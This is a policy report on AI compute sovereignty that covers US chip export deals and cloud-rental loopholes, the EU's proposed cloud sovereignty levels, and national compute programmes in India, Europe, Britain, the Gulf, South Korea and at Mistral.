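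The American government has since preferred to bargain country by country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also accepted limits on technology cooperation with China. Such terms can remain effective after the purchase, because a state that expects to buy the next generation of chips has a reason to keep its promises about the current one. The American export programme offers a friendlier version of this exchange, with faster licences for buyers of approved packages.

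Renting is the main gap in these controls. A Chinese company cannot buy Nvidia's best chips for its Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, but it has been able to rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Japanese cloud. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later the Financial Times reported that China's Tencent was using Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Neither arrangement appeared to break American law.

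American officials warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer was training models for military or weapons use. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule against evading export restrictions through data centres in third countries goes further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on whether chips can be a permanent chokepoint, partly because illegal trade in them is growing faster than regulators can respond.

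Tighter rules on renting would affect customers who have nothing to do with China. A regional cloud would have to check who its customers are, and might have to report on them to the American government. If it rented to the wrong company, it could lose its next shipment of chips, delaying service for its other customers. A ministry choosing a regional cloud should therefore ask who the other large tenants are, and whether the provider's chip licences let it serve the ministry's own foreign contractors. Chinese chips would avoid these American conditions but would make the buyer dependent on Beijing.

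### Whether cut-offs are too rare and costly to plan for

Defenders of foreign suppliers can reply that a government has strong reasons not to cut off access. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick end to the Anthropic dispute because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban has led European and Asian customers to look for more reliable suppliers and made open-weight models more attractive. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that countries afraid of losing access may turn to Chinese AI.

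Information also tends to get past government controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading either. Such spread makes a permanent cut-off less useful to the state that orders it, but does little to help a customer who has just lost service.

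The cases support part of this reply. Washington did not order a hyperscaler to stop serving an allied state in any of them, and the long cut-offs hit Russia, Iran and individual Chinese companies. The others were short, at 19 days for Fable, five weeks for the chip-design software and about a week for Nayara. But the costs seem to deter deliberate cut-offs of allies much better than accidental ones. In June, Commerce was worried about a security flaw, and allied hospitals and ministries lost the models because Anthropic could not separate their users from anyone else's. Microsoft was obeying sanctions aimed at Russia when it cut off an Indian refinery. An ally on good terms with Washington is still exposed to such decisions.

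The threat of a cut-off can also work without being carried out. Since June, a foreign minister negotiating over tariffs or Chinese equipment has known that the American government can withdraw a model in an evening and restore it to some users before others. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The EU's proposed sovereignty levels are partly a legal response to that fear.

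The expected loss depends on which service is cut off. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so a company whose software could switch models lost only the difference between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had built its work around Fable, with no tested alternative, could have lost days of work. Losing a cloud account is much worse because the company may lose its records, logins and backups along with the model.

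The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost a small buyer about $2.1 million a year. By a rough calculation, if a ministry expects one serious cut-off in 20 years, an otherwise idle reserve of this size pays for itself only if that cut-off would cost more than $42 million, or about $2.2 million a day if it lasted as long as June's. A tax authority or a national health service could plausibly lose that much, but an office that uses AI to summarise letters could not.

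Most buyers can get a good deal of protection for less money by keeping a current copy of their data with a different company, writing their software so that it can call several models, and testing the replacement before they need it. The short cut-offs lasted one to five weeks, so a plan that keeps essential work going for two months would have covered all of them. Governments that run power grids or armed forces have reason to prepare for a longer break, and they need their own machines, stored models and staff who can run them without foreign help.

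## What the EU's proposed sovereignty levels would change

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government restricted Anthropic's models, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty and set the minimum level for each public body. It is still a bill, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, can change any part of it.

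### Data-centre zones

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says the EU has too few data centres, most of them in a handful of places, and depends on foreign suppliers. Three non-EU hyperscalers hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, places these problems at consecutive stages of one value chain, since cloud services need machines to run on.

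The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17% to 25% a year. European cloud spending is already growing by 24% a year. If demand for machines grows about as fast as spending, capacity would keep up only if it tripled in about five years.

Every country where companies are building data centres would have to mark out at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. Normally a developer picks a site and then applies for planning, environmental and other permits. In a zone, the government would first carry out the general assessments for the whole area and issue one baseline permit. Developers would need further permits only for anything the baseline permit doesn't cover, and officials would have at most 12 months to decide on a complete application.

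The baseline permit does not cover connection to the electricity grid, so a developer could get its permit within a year and still wait for power. The bill addresses this only indirectly. Where appropriate, governments would study each zone's energy needs at least every three years, and grid companies would have to take the results into account in their plans.

Amazon could build in these zones on the same terms as Scaleway, which is partly why Connect Europe fears that they would mostly benefit large incumbents. But the sovereignty rules treat the two companies very differently. A hyperscaler might build quickly in a Spanish zone and then be unable to sell the Spanish defence ministry any service from that site.

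### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria for each sovereignty level. A service at levels 2 to 4 must also meet the criteria of the levels below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, machines and customer data in the EU | Subcontractors in the EU too | As level 2 | As level 2 |
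| Staff | Outside contractors may give support from abroad, with safeguards | All in the EU, and EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens, with support from EU residents | As level 3 |
| Ownership | Foreign owners allowed, with one condition | Foreign owners allowed if they cannot reach data or disrupt the service | European control, or control from an approved country | European control only |
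| Software | Up-to-date security | Full list of components, with code audits and a replacement plan for foreign software | As level 2 | No foreign control over how the software develops |
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor, every year | As level 2 | As level 2 |

Level 1's condition on foreign owners concerns countries that require companies to report newly found software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government could use such reports to attack the service. China has had such a rule since 2021.

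At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must show that its owner cannot read customers' data, degrade the service or make the provider enforce another country's sanctions. It must also block any feature that would let someone disable its software remotely. These criteria fit the recent cut-offs fairly closely, since a provider must explain how it would respond to sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

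For level 3, auditors would trace a company's shareholders up to its ultimate owners and check who can appoint directors or block decisions. They would also look for influence through commercial and financial links. Under Article 18 of the bill, the Commission could approve a foreign country, which would let companies from that country apply. The country would need EU-approved data protection and an open cloud market, and it could not have the power to make a provider disrupt its service.

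Level 4 applies a similar test to the software. No foreign state or company may have "effective control" over a component. Such control includes the ability to influence the component's technical direction, security fixes or long-term survival.

The criteria exclude chips and AI models at every level. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but the rules cover only how the provider delivers it. A ministry could therefore run Kimi K3 or an American model on a level 3 cloud. A high level would not have kept a ministry from losing Fable in June either, because the order went to Anthropic and not to any cloud provider.

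### How a public body would learn its level

Public bodies would mostly not choose their own level. For example, a hospital might store scans in the cloud and run a model on them. Within a year of the law entering into force, its government would have to list the public activities that help preserve "public order" in fields including health, energy, transport, defence and policing. If the hospital's work is on the list, officials would assign it level 2, 3 or 4 based on how sensitive its data is and what would happen if a foreign state read the data or the service stopped. A town library would probably not be on the list, so level 1 would be enough.

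If the hospital's current cloud did not meet the required sovereignty level, the hospital would have to move within 12 months, which is a short time for an organisation that uses many managed services.

The Commission would write the method for these assessments and review the results. If it thought a government had chosen badly, it could impose a different level after a vote by a committee of member states. Governments would repeat the assessments every two years.

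A public body could buy outside the levels if no recognised service meets its needs, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if complying would cost disproportionately more. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, notes that the bill does not define "disproportionate", whereas the EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. Eubelius expects rival bidders to challenge public bodies that use the cost exemption. That exemption would be hard to justify for rented GPUs, because Nebius charges less per hour than AWS. Public bodies are more likely to need an exemption for managed databases and other services that many European providers do not offer.

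### Where four kinds of supplier would probably land

| Supplier | Example | Highest level it would probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's ordinary EU region | AWS in Frankfurt | 1 |
| Hyperscaler's separately run European subsidiary | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | 2, if auditors accept its safeguards |
| European company using a hyperscaler's software | Bleu | 3 |
| European GPU cloud on Nvidia chips | Scaleway, perhaps Nebius | 3, if Nvidia's software passes the audit |

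An ordinary EU region already has its machines in the right place, but AWS might still have to change how it handles metadata and telemetry to reach level 1. These technical records of how customers use a service must also stay in the EU unless the customer decides otherwise. The obstacle at level 2 is staff, because hyperscalers use engineers around the world to run and repair their regions. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud would probably also fail level 2, because engineers outside Europe can still get supervised remote access.

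The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is the hardest case, because Amazon could still receive an American order to hand over data or stop the service. The European Commission writes that hyperscalers' tailored versions of their services do not solve the problem of foreign laws. But the level 2 criteria include safeguards against a foreign owner, so Amazon can argue that the service's local staff and ability to run disconnected are enough.

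Amazon would choose and pay the auditor, which could make a favourable opinion more likely. A national authority would then have to approve the result. Other countries' authorities could object, and the Commission would decide any remaining dispute. Amazon could not reach Level 3 unless the Commission approved the United States, and to do that the Commission would have to overlook the CLOUD Act, American sanctions and the order that withdrew Fable.

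Bleu would find it hard to reach level 3, even though it is French-owned and the level allows foreign software. It could not use support from companies under foreign control, so it would have to solve most problems with Azure without Microsoft's engineers. It would also need a plan for replacing Azure, which accounts for almost everything it sells. An auditor might also decide that Microsoft influences Bleu's strategy through the licence. Even if Bleu reached level 3, it could go no higher, because Microsoft decides how Azure develops.

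Scaleway has a French parent company and should pass the ownership test. Nebius would have to prove more about its shareholders and separate its American data centres from its European business. Large prepayments from foreign customers could also count as financial links, but only if auditors found that a customer could steer Nebius's decisions.

Both companies could use Nvidia's GPUs freely, but the drivers and CUDA that come with them are software. At levels 2 and 3, auditors would need to examine the source code of any security-relevant parts, and Nvidia keeps the core of CUDA private. A provider that rented out bare machines might argue that its customers install CUDA themselves, but one that supplied CUDA as part of its service could not reach level 4.

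Level 4 could exclude services built on open-source software such as Kubernetes and PyTorch, because American foundations oversee these projects and American companies contribute much of the code. A provider could argue that the licence lets it maintain its own version if it disagrees with changes to the project. The criteria do not specify whether that is enough, so companies may not know how to reach level 4 until auditors have judged the first cases.

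### Critics who find the bill too weak

Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the bill would probably preserve the status quo. Warso and Irion put about 70% of public-sector activity at level 1, where an ordinary hyperscaler region would be enough. They also expect level 2 to admit "sovereign" versions of American clouds, as the AWS case suggests.

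Critics of the public-order threshold want to drop it or at least define it broadly. The European Commission has a legal reason to keep it, because the bill relies on the public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, and a town could hardly use that exception for routine purchases. The Commission also argues that most public services do not need the highest levels.

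Warso and Irion fear that level 1 would become the maximum for those services. The draft is unclear, because the Commission's explanatory text describes level 1 as a minimum, but the article itself requires the public bodies concerned to use level 1 services without calling that level a minimum. A town could presumably accept a level 3 service that won on merit, but it might not be able to require one.

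The proposed levels leave out hardware, which makes them a poor measure of dependence, since a halt to GPU exports would affect services at every level equally. But if the criteria covered accelerators, almost no AI service could meet the higher levels, because Europe has no substitute for Nvidia or AMD. The Commission is dealing with hardware risks in a separate revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Requiring providers to disclose their chip suppliers and stocks of spare parts would be a more practical first step than a ban.

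Warso and Irion also identify a gap that is easier to close. Levels 2 to 4 forbid foreign companies from training AI on data that customers generate by using the service. The ban does not clearly cover files that customers upload, or a European provider's own models. The list of evidence for auditors is broader and includes contracts that allow all such data to be used only for running the service, but it is only indicative. Warso and Irion would require the public body's permission for any training.

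### Critics who find it discriminatory

CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the bill excludes trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, wants the EU to replace such tests with technical security criteria that anyone can verify.

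Its objection applies to levels 3 and 4 but not to levels 1 and 2, which foreign-owned companies can reach. Technical criteria such as encryption also offer little protection against an order to end the service.

CCIA is more persuasive on the approval of foreign countries, arguing that no major technology producer, including the EU itself, meets the conditions. When EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara Energy in India, Europe used the kind of power that would disqualify another country. The bill tolerates foreign sanctions that are legitimate under European law, which might help a close partner such as Britain or Japan, but this exception may turn out to be very narrow.

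How much of the market American companies would lose depends on decisions that governments have not yet made. If 70% of public activity stayed at level 1 and countries put half of the rest at level 2, American-owned clouds could still compete for 85% of all public activity. The share of spending could be different, since defence ministries and hospitals may spend more on computing than libraries do. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, expects countries to apply the levels differently and warns that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

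CCIA also objects that the rules could reach private companies. Banks and energy firms may carry out the same assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory in critical sectors. Parliament or the Council could block such a decision within two months but could not amend it. CCIA wants any extension to go through the full legislative process. The Commission may not need this power, since it expects private firms in regulated industries to copy public requirements anyway.

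### Points for European content

The bill would also give European suppliers a small advantage in competitions that remain open to everyone. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to award some points for "Union added value", which bidders would earn in ways such as using European software or hardware, or technology from EU-funded research. The maximum suggested in the bill's introductory notes is 15 points out of 120.

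Suppose an American bidder scores 90 of the 105 other points and 3 for added value, for a total of 93. A European bidder with 13 for added value would win with 81 of the other points. The preference can therefore offset a moderately worse or more expensive offer, but not a much worse one. EuroStack's plan would have rejected the American bidder before scoring. Under the bill, the criterion must not decide the contract, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring system in which any points can decide a close contest. Losing bidders could well challenge this in court.

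Hardware counts toward the score but not toward the levels. Most bidders for AI work would offer the same American GPUs, so their hardware scores would rarely differ until European accelerators are on sale.

Larger orders might help European providers more than these points would. The bill would let the Commission buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national and local bodies, once at least two countries sign an agreement with it. A joint order from several countries could be much larger than the EU's existing sovereign cloud tender, and a regional provider could use the order to get a bank loan, as IREN did with its Microsoft contract.

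The open-source clause is weaker than its "open source first" title. Governments would have to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, but those bodies could still buy a closed product after weighing cost, security and functions. Public bodies would not have to publish their own software, but those that did would have to list it in an EU catalogue. Warso and Irion want a binding rule, which would do more to help ministries change suppliers.

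### Parliament and the Council in late 2026

In late 2026, the European Parliament and the Council were still working on the bill. They decide on equal terms, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Council had asked for common criteria for sovereign clouds in December 2025, so governments accepted the idea before they saw these levels.

*EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (Euronews, 2026) reported in November that members of the European Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete globally. The data-centre half of the bill has also met resistance. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) welcomes a Parliament report that pushes back against the Commission's "AI first" approach. The bill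 would require national strategies to follow this principle, under which organisations consider what AI could do whenever they rethink their work. Cattan sees the principle as Big Tech's vision and says it conflicts with what many Europeans want from data centres.

Once Parliament and the Council each settle on a position, their negotiators will have to agree on one text. Covington's lawyers expect the sovereignty levels to be one of the main disputes.

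Public purchases would change slowly even after that. If the law entered into force in January 2028, governments would have until January 2029 to finish their assessments, and hospitals and ministries that had to move could take until early 2030. A ministry that signs a three-year cloud contract in early 2027 could probably complete the contract before having to switch.

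## What countries have got from their compute programmes

A ministry can move to a local cloud only if one exists with enough accelerators. The EU, Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have all used public money or diplomacy to get more AI computing capacity at home. In France, the AI lab Mistral is borrowing from banks to build its own cloud. SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026) cites a CNAS index of more than 130 national AI initiatives. Over 80% of the initiatives' disclosed funding is in the Middle East and East Asia, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 52% of the initiatives.

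| Programme | Money | Accelerators installed or ordered | Plans | Owner and operator | Chips and systems | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About €500 million for JUPITER, the largest machine | About 24,000 in JUPITER, more elsewhere | A second machine of that class in 2027 | EU and member states own, public computing centres run | Nvidia and AMD chips, several systems by France's Eviden | Researchers, start-ups, small firms |
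| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion sought, €1 billion committed | None yet | Up to seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each | Public-private partnerships | American chips | Developers of large models |
| UK: Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 | Twentyfold growth in public AI computing by 2030 | University of Bristol | Nvidia chips, HPE system | Researchers, the AI Security Institute |
| India: subsidised pool | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) for the whole AI mission | 38,231 on offer, 7,418 in use by one 2026 count | 10,000 more | About 15 private clouds | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon chips | Start-ups, universities, government bodies |
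| UAE: Abu Dhabi campus | State-linked and private investors | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | 5 gigawatts | G42 builds, OpenAI and Oracle run the Stargate part | Nvidia chips, Oracle cloud | OpenAI, other American companies, G42 |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | State investment fund, including a $10 billion AMD partnership | 18,000 Nvidia GPUs | Eleven data centres of 200 megawatts | Humain | Nvidia and AMD | Humain, xAI and other tenants |
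| South Korea | ₩1.46 trillion (about $1 billion) in 2025 | About 13,000 | Over 260,000, mostly for private firms | State buys, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao run | Nvidia | Universities, companies, national model teams |
| France: Mistral | $830 million loan | 13,800 | 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027 | Mistral | Nvidia | Mistral and its customers |

### India's cheap and half-empty pool

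India has the most detailed figures on use of the machines. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, buys few GPUs itself. Private companies buy most of them and bid an hourly price, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill for approved projects. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that users pay about ₹65 an hour.

That is roughly the price of an average chip. The average lowest bid was nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and a 40% subsidy would bring it down to ₹69. Better chips cost more. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) includes an H100 at ₹153 an hour, then about $1.80, in a list of bids from May 2025. After the subsidy, a user would pay about $1.10, a quarter of what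 Nebius charges now.

Even at that price, most of the pool has stood idle. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and 15,114 of around 40,000 GPUs in use. A month later, Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth were in use. veda.ng, a personal site, relays figures that The Economic Times took from a letter the mission sent to its providers. Of 33,099 committed GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418. The two reports therefore probably measured different things, and the February count may include GPUs assigned to users who had not started using them.

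A provider that earned ₹153 an hour on an H100 for 22% of the year would take in about $3,400, far less than the roughly $16,000 a year that a $50,000 accelerator costs its owner.

A few companies have received most of the computing. By August 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026). The average project got about 39,000 hours, enough to keep four or five GPUs busy for a year. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages, got 4,096 H100s from the provider Yotta. Over the reported six months, that is 18 million GPU-hours, more than the government's total, which evidently leaves out Sarvam's share. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the cost of Sarvam's allocation at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy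 at ₹98.68 crore, the usual 40%.

Takshashila blames the approval process for the low number of users. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with five or more citations each, and a start-up needs official recognition and a record in AI. Once a month, the mission automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, an amount that would keep one eight-GPU server busy for 26 days. Larger requests go to a committee. Telecom Live points to slow installation and users' lack of money, since even a subsidised user pays at least 60% of the price.

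Meanwhile, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) found that other Indian AI companies, though funded, were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. GPUs in the pool can sit idle during this shortage because the pool allots a set number of hours to each approved project, while a start-up with paying customers needs machines immediately and for as long as those customers stay.

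In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is therefore likely to encourage the providers to sell to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The providers had asked for this, and would have had reason to even if Indian demand had been stronger, because the median H100 on the world market rents for more than twice what they charge in India.

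The government has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and allocate it to applicants later. If it buys every hour of the five years, at ₹115 an hour this would cost about ₹5,000 crore, almost half the mission's budget. Under the new terms the state, not the providers, would bear the cost of idle machines, including those left unused because the ministry is slow to approve applications.

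India's programme has spent little public money so far, less than 3% of its outlay. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), which covers a parliamentary committee's report on the electronics ministry's budget, puts spending at ₹19 crore in the programme's first financial year and ₹257 crore in the first nine months of its second. Officials told the committee that they had needed time to set up institutions and write guidelines.

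India has got new models from its compute programme. Sarvam has launched two, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other teams have released speech, video and multilingual models. The developers keep the intellectual property, and Takshashila complains that they don't have to share models or datasets in return for cheap computing. The state may get a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, as Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the subsidy is to convert into shares. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, that stake would be worth $15–30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $11 million.

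Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission should spend more on data. Over 40% of its budget goes on computing, which he expects to get cheaper anyway, whereas nobody else will collect speech and text in India's many languages. GPU rents rose in 2026, so a country that waited for lower prices would have paid more that year. But his case for data is strong as long as most of the mission's GPUs are idle, because more GPUs would not help projects waiting for approval.

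### Public supercomputers in Europe and Britain

Since 2024, EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, has been turning its machines into "AI factories", where staff help start-ups and researchers use them. There are 19 AI factories. The largest machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025.

EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers. LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo, joined the list for the first time, and Alice Recoque, a French machine with AMD accelerators, is due in 2027. The ranking overstates Europe's standing in AI because it uses a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters more to physicists than to AI developers, and because many companies never enter their AI clusters.

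Start-ups and small firms can use the AI factories free of charge for research and development, and EuroHPC aims to answer the smallest requests within a few working days. European developers have trained models on EuroHPC machines. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo for their help. The Latvian company Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, in Finland, and used them to build a 30-billion-parameter model for smaller European languages. Sarvam received nine times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips.

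Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It opened in July 2025, less than two years after the government chose the site. Academic researchers and the government's AI Security Institute use it for free. A team led by University College London used it to adapt an open Nvidia model to reason in Welsh.

Isambard-AI looks like good value if it stays busy. At 80% utilisation, its 5,448 chips could provide about 38 million chip-hours a year. Renting that much computing would cost about $105 million a year at $2.74 an hour, the price of an H100 in completed rentals in October 2026. The machine cost roughly $300 million, or about three years of that rent, excluding the electricity and staff needed to run it. Britain bought it in 2023, before the shortage of 2026 pushed up rents.

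Public supercomputing centres allocate free hours by project and do not promise to keep a service running for years, so the hours suit a researcher with a finite project much better than a company with customers. European start-ups that succeed on an AI factory therefore still need a commercial cloud.

### The gigafactories so far

The EU's next step is a far larger programme of AI "gigafactories". Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the computing power of the largest data centre now running in the EU. Together the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing. The EU and its members would provide about €10 billion, and private investors the other €20 billion. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when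 bidding opened. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* adds that strong early interest had led the EU to raise the number of sites to seven.

The budget looks too small for seven sites of that size. Divided equally, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) a site. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3–5 billion for 100,000 GPUs would just fit within that. At the price IREN paid for its GB300s and related equipment, 100,000 would cost $7.6 billion, excluding buildings and power lines. The Commission may get fewer sites, or it may need investors to provide much more than two-thirds of the money.

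Those investors will ask who will rent the machines. CoreWeave and IREN could borrow because each already had a long contract with a large customer, and the EU has few AI companies big enough to use 100,000 GPUs. Public bodies could sign such contracts together, but they would owe the rent even if their staff didn't use the machines, as the Indian government will under its new terms.

### Gulf campuses and their foreign tenants

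The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus that the technology group G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and 2.5 million Nvidia chips. OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE, is to have 1 gigawatt, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

Saudi Arabia founded the AI company Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund. SiliconANGLE reports that Humain has eleven data centres under construction, each of 200 megawatts, and a $10 billion partnership with AMD for 500 megawatts of computing. The oil company Aramco has a minority stake in Humain, which aims to become the world's third-largest AI provider, behind the United States and China.

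The chips ordered or approved so far are a small part of these plans. Syed and colleagues report that Humain has procured 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The US government has approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. If each GPU uses 2.6 kilowatts, as at IREN, 35,000 would use about 91 megawatts, or 4% of the capacity that Humain is building. G42's 35,000 would be 1.4% of the 2.5 million chips planned for its campus. American companies that operate in the Gulf have separate licences, so the data centres may fill faster than these figures suggest, but the additional chips would belong to those companies.

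Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year under a preliminary agreement with Washington. A fifth would go to G42, and most of the rest to American companies. Under that plan, the UAE would earn rent, attract engineers and probably gain influence in Washington, but its ministries would have no special claim on most of the chips.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also have their own AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon family with open weights, including an Arabic version, and the Saudi company Humain develops an Arabic model called ALLaM. Such models need only a small fraction of the computing capacity of the two countries' planned campuses.

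A country that hosts these sites has to supply power and, depending on the cooling system, a lot of water. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 H100s with evaporative cooling would use 34 million litres a year in the UAE, where desalination provides 42% of the drinking water. Cooling the chips in tanks of liquid would cut this by 98%. These estimates come from a model, not measurements at the sites, and assume water use at the top of the range because of the desert climate.

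### South Korea's shared purchase and Mistral's own cloud

In South Korea, the government buys GPUs and private companies run them. In 2025 it bought about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs at nearly $80,000 each, including related equipment, which is close to what IREN paid. Three Korean companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, run them in their own data centres and make most of them available to universities, companies and the teams building national models. In October 2025 the government and Nvidia announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs. The government was to get up to 50,000, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver the rest.

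The Korean government can also take GPUs back. In 2025 it chose five teams to build a national model and planned to drop the weakest in stages. It dropped two in January 2026, including Naver Cloud, which lost its place partly because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen. By then the three remaining teams had built models with about 100 billion to 519 billion parameters. India picked more teams and let them keep their models, but it had no comparable contest for GPUs.

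Mistral is financing a data centre itself. SiliconANGLE reports that it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, outside Paris, with 13,800 GB300 GPUs and 44 megawatts of power. The loan is about $60,000 per GPU, around four-fifths of what IREN paid for the same chips, so Mistral needs its investors' money for the rest of the chips' cost and for the building.

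A lab that builds a cloud is a guaranteed customer for it. Mistral can use any idle GPUs to train its next model, which a regional cloud cannot do. But other customers have to trust that Mistral will not take capacity away from them when it needs the machines. Anthropic has warned investors that its own cloud suppliers might do this to it. The loan is also a large commitment for a company much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the chips will age while Mistral repays it.

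### Agreements between labs and governments

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a standard offer to governments. OpenAI would help a country build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and the country would help to pay and would invest in OpenAI's American sites. The UAE was the first to agree. It promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.

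Other agreements are looser. In July 2025 the British government signed a legally non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on AI in public services and possible infrastructure investment. Two months later OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which was to start with up to 8,000 GPUs. In Germany, OpenAI and SAP planned to offer OpenAI's models to public servants through SAP's Delos Cloud. The French armed forces have a framework agreement with Mistral that lets them run its models on French infrastructure.

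These agreements bring computing closer to its users, but most leave the lab in control of the model. If the US government issued an order like that of June 2026 against OpenAI, the machines in Abu Dhabi would keep running but lose OpenAI's best models, while the French armed forces would keep both their machines and their models. A non-binding memorandum cannot provide the guaranteed access that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

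### The scale of private sites

Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, which made it the largest AI data centre in operation. The comparison below is approximate because some of the other figures also include cooling and site equipment.

| Site or programme | Power in megawatts | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
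| Isambard-AI | 5 | 0.5% |
| JUPITER | About 16 | 1.7% |
| Mistral's site near Paris | 44 | 5% |
| India's whole pool, if every GPU were an H100 | 49 | 5% |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | 260–320 | 27–34% |
| Humain's eleven data centres, under construction | 2,200 | 2.3 times |
| Abu Dhabi campus, planned | 5,000 | 5.3 times |

The estimate for India is based on Syed and colleagues' figure of 1.31 megawatts for 1,024 H100s. The estimate is probably too high, because many of the pool's chips are smaller. The gigafactory range is based on the power per GPU at IREN's and Mistral's sites.

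Public compute programmes are small compared with private spending. In June 2026 Anthropic was renting about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, more than three gigafactories' worth. The five largest cloud operators spent about $2 billion a day on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the gigafactories' €30 billion in two and a half weeks and India's five-year budget in 15 hours.

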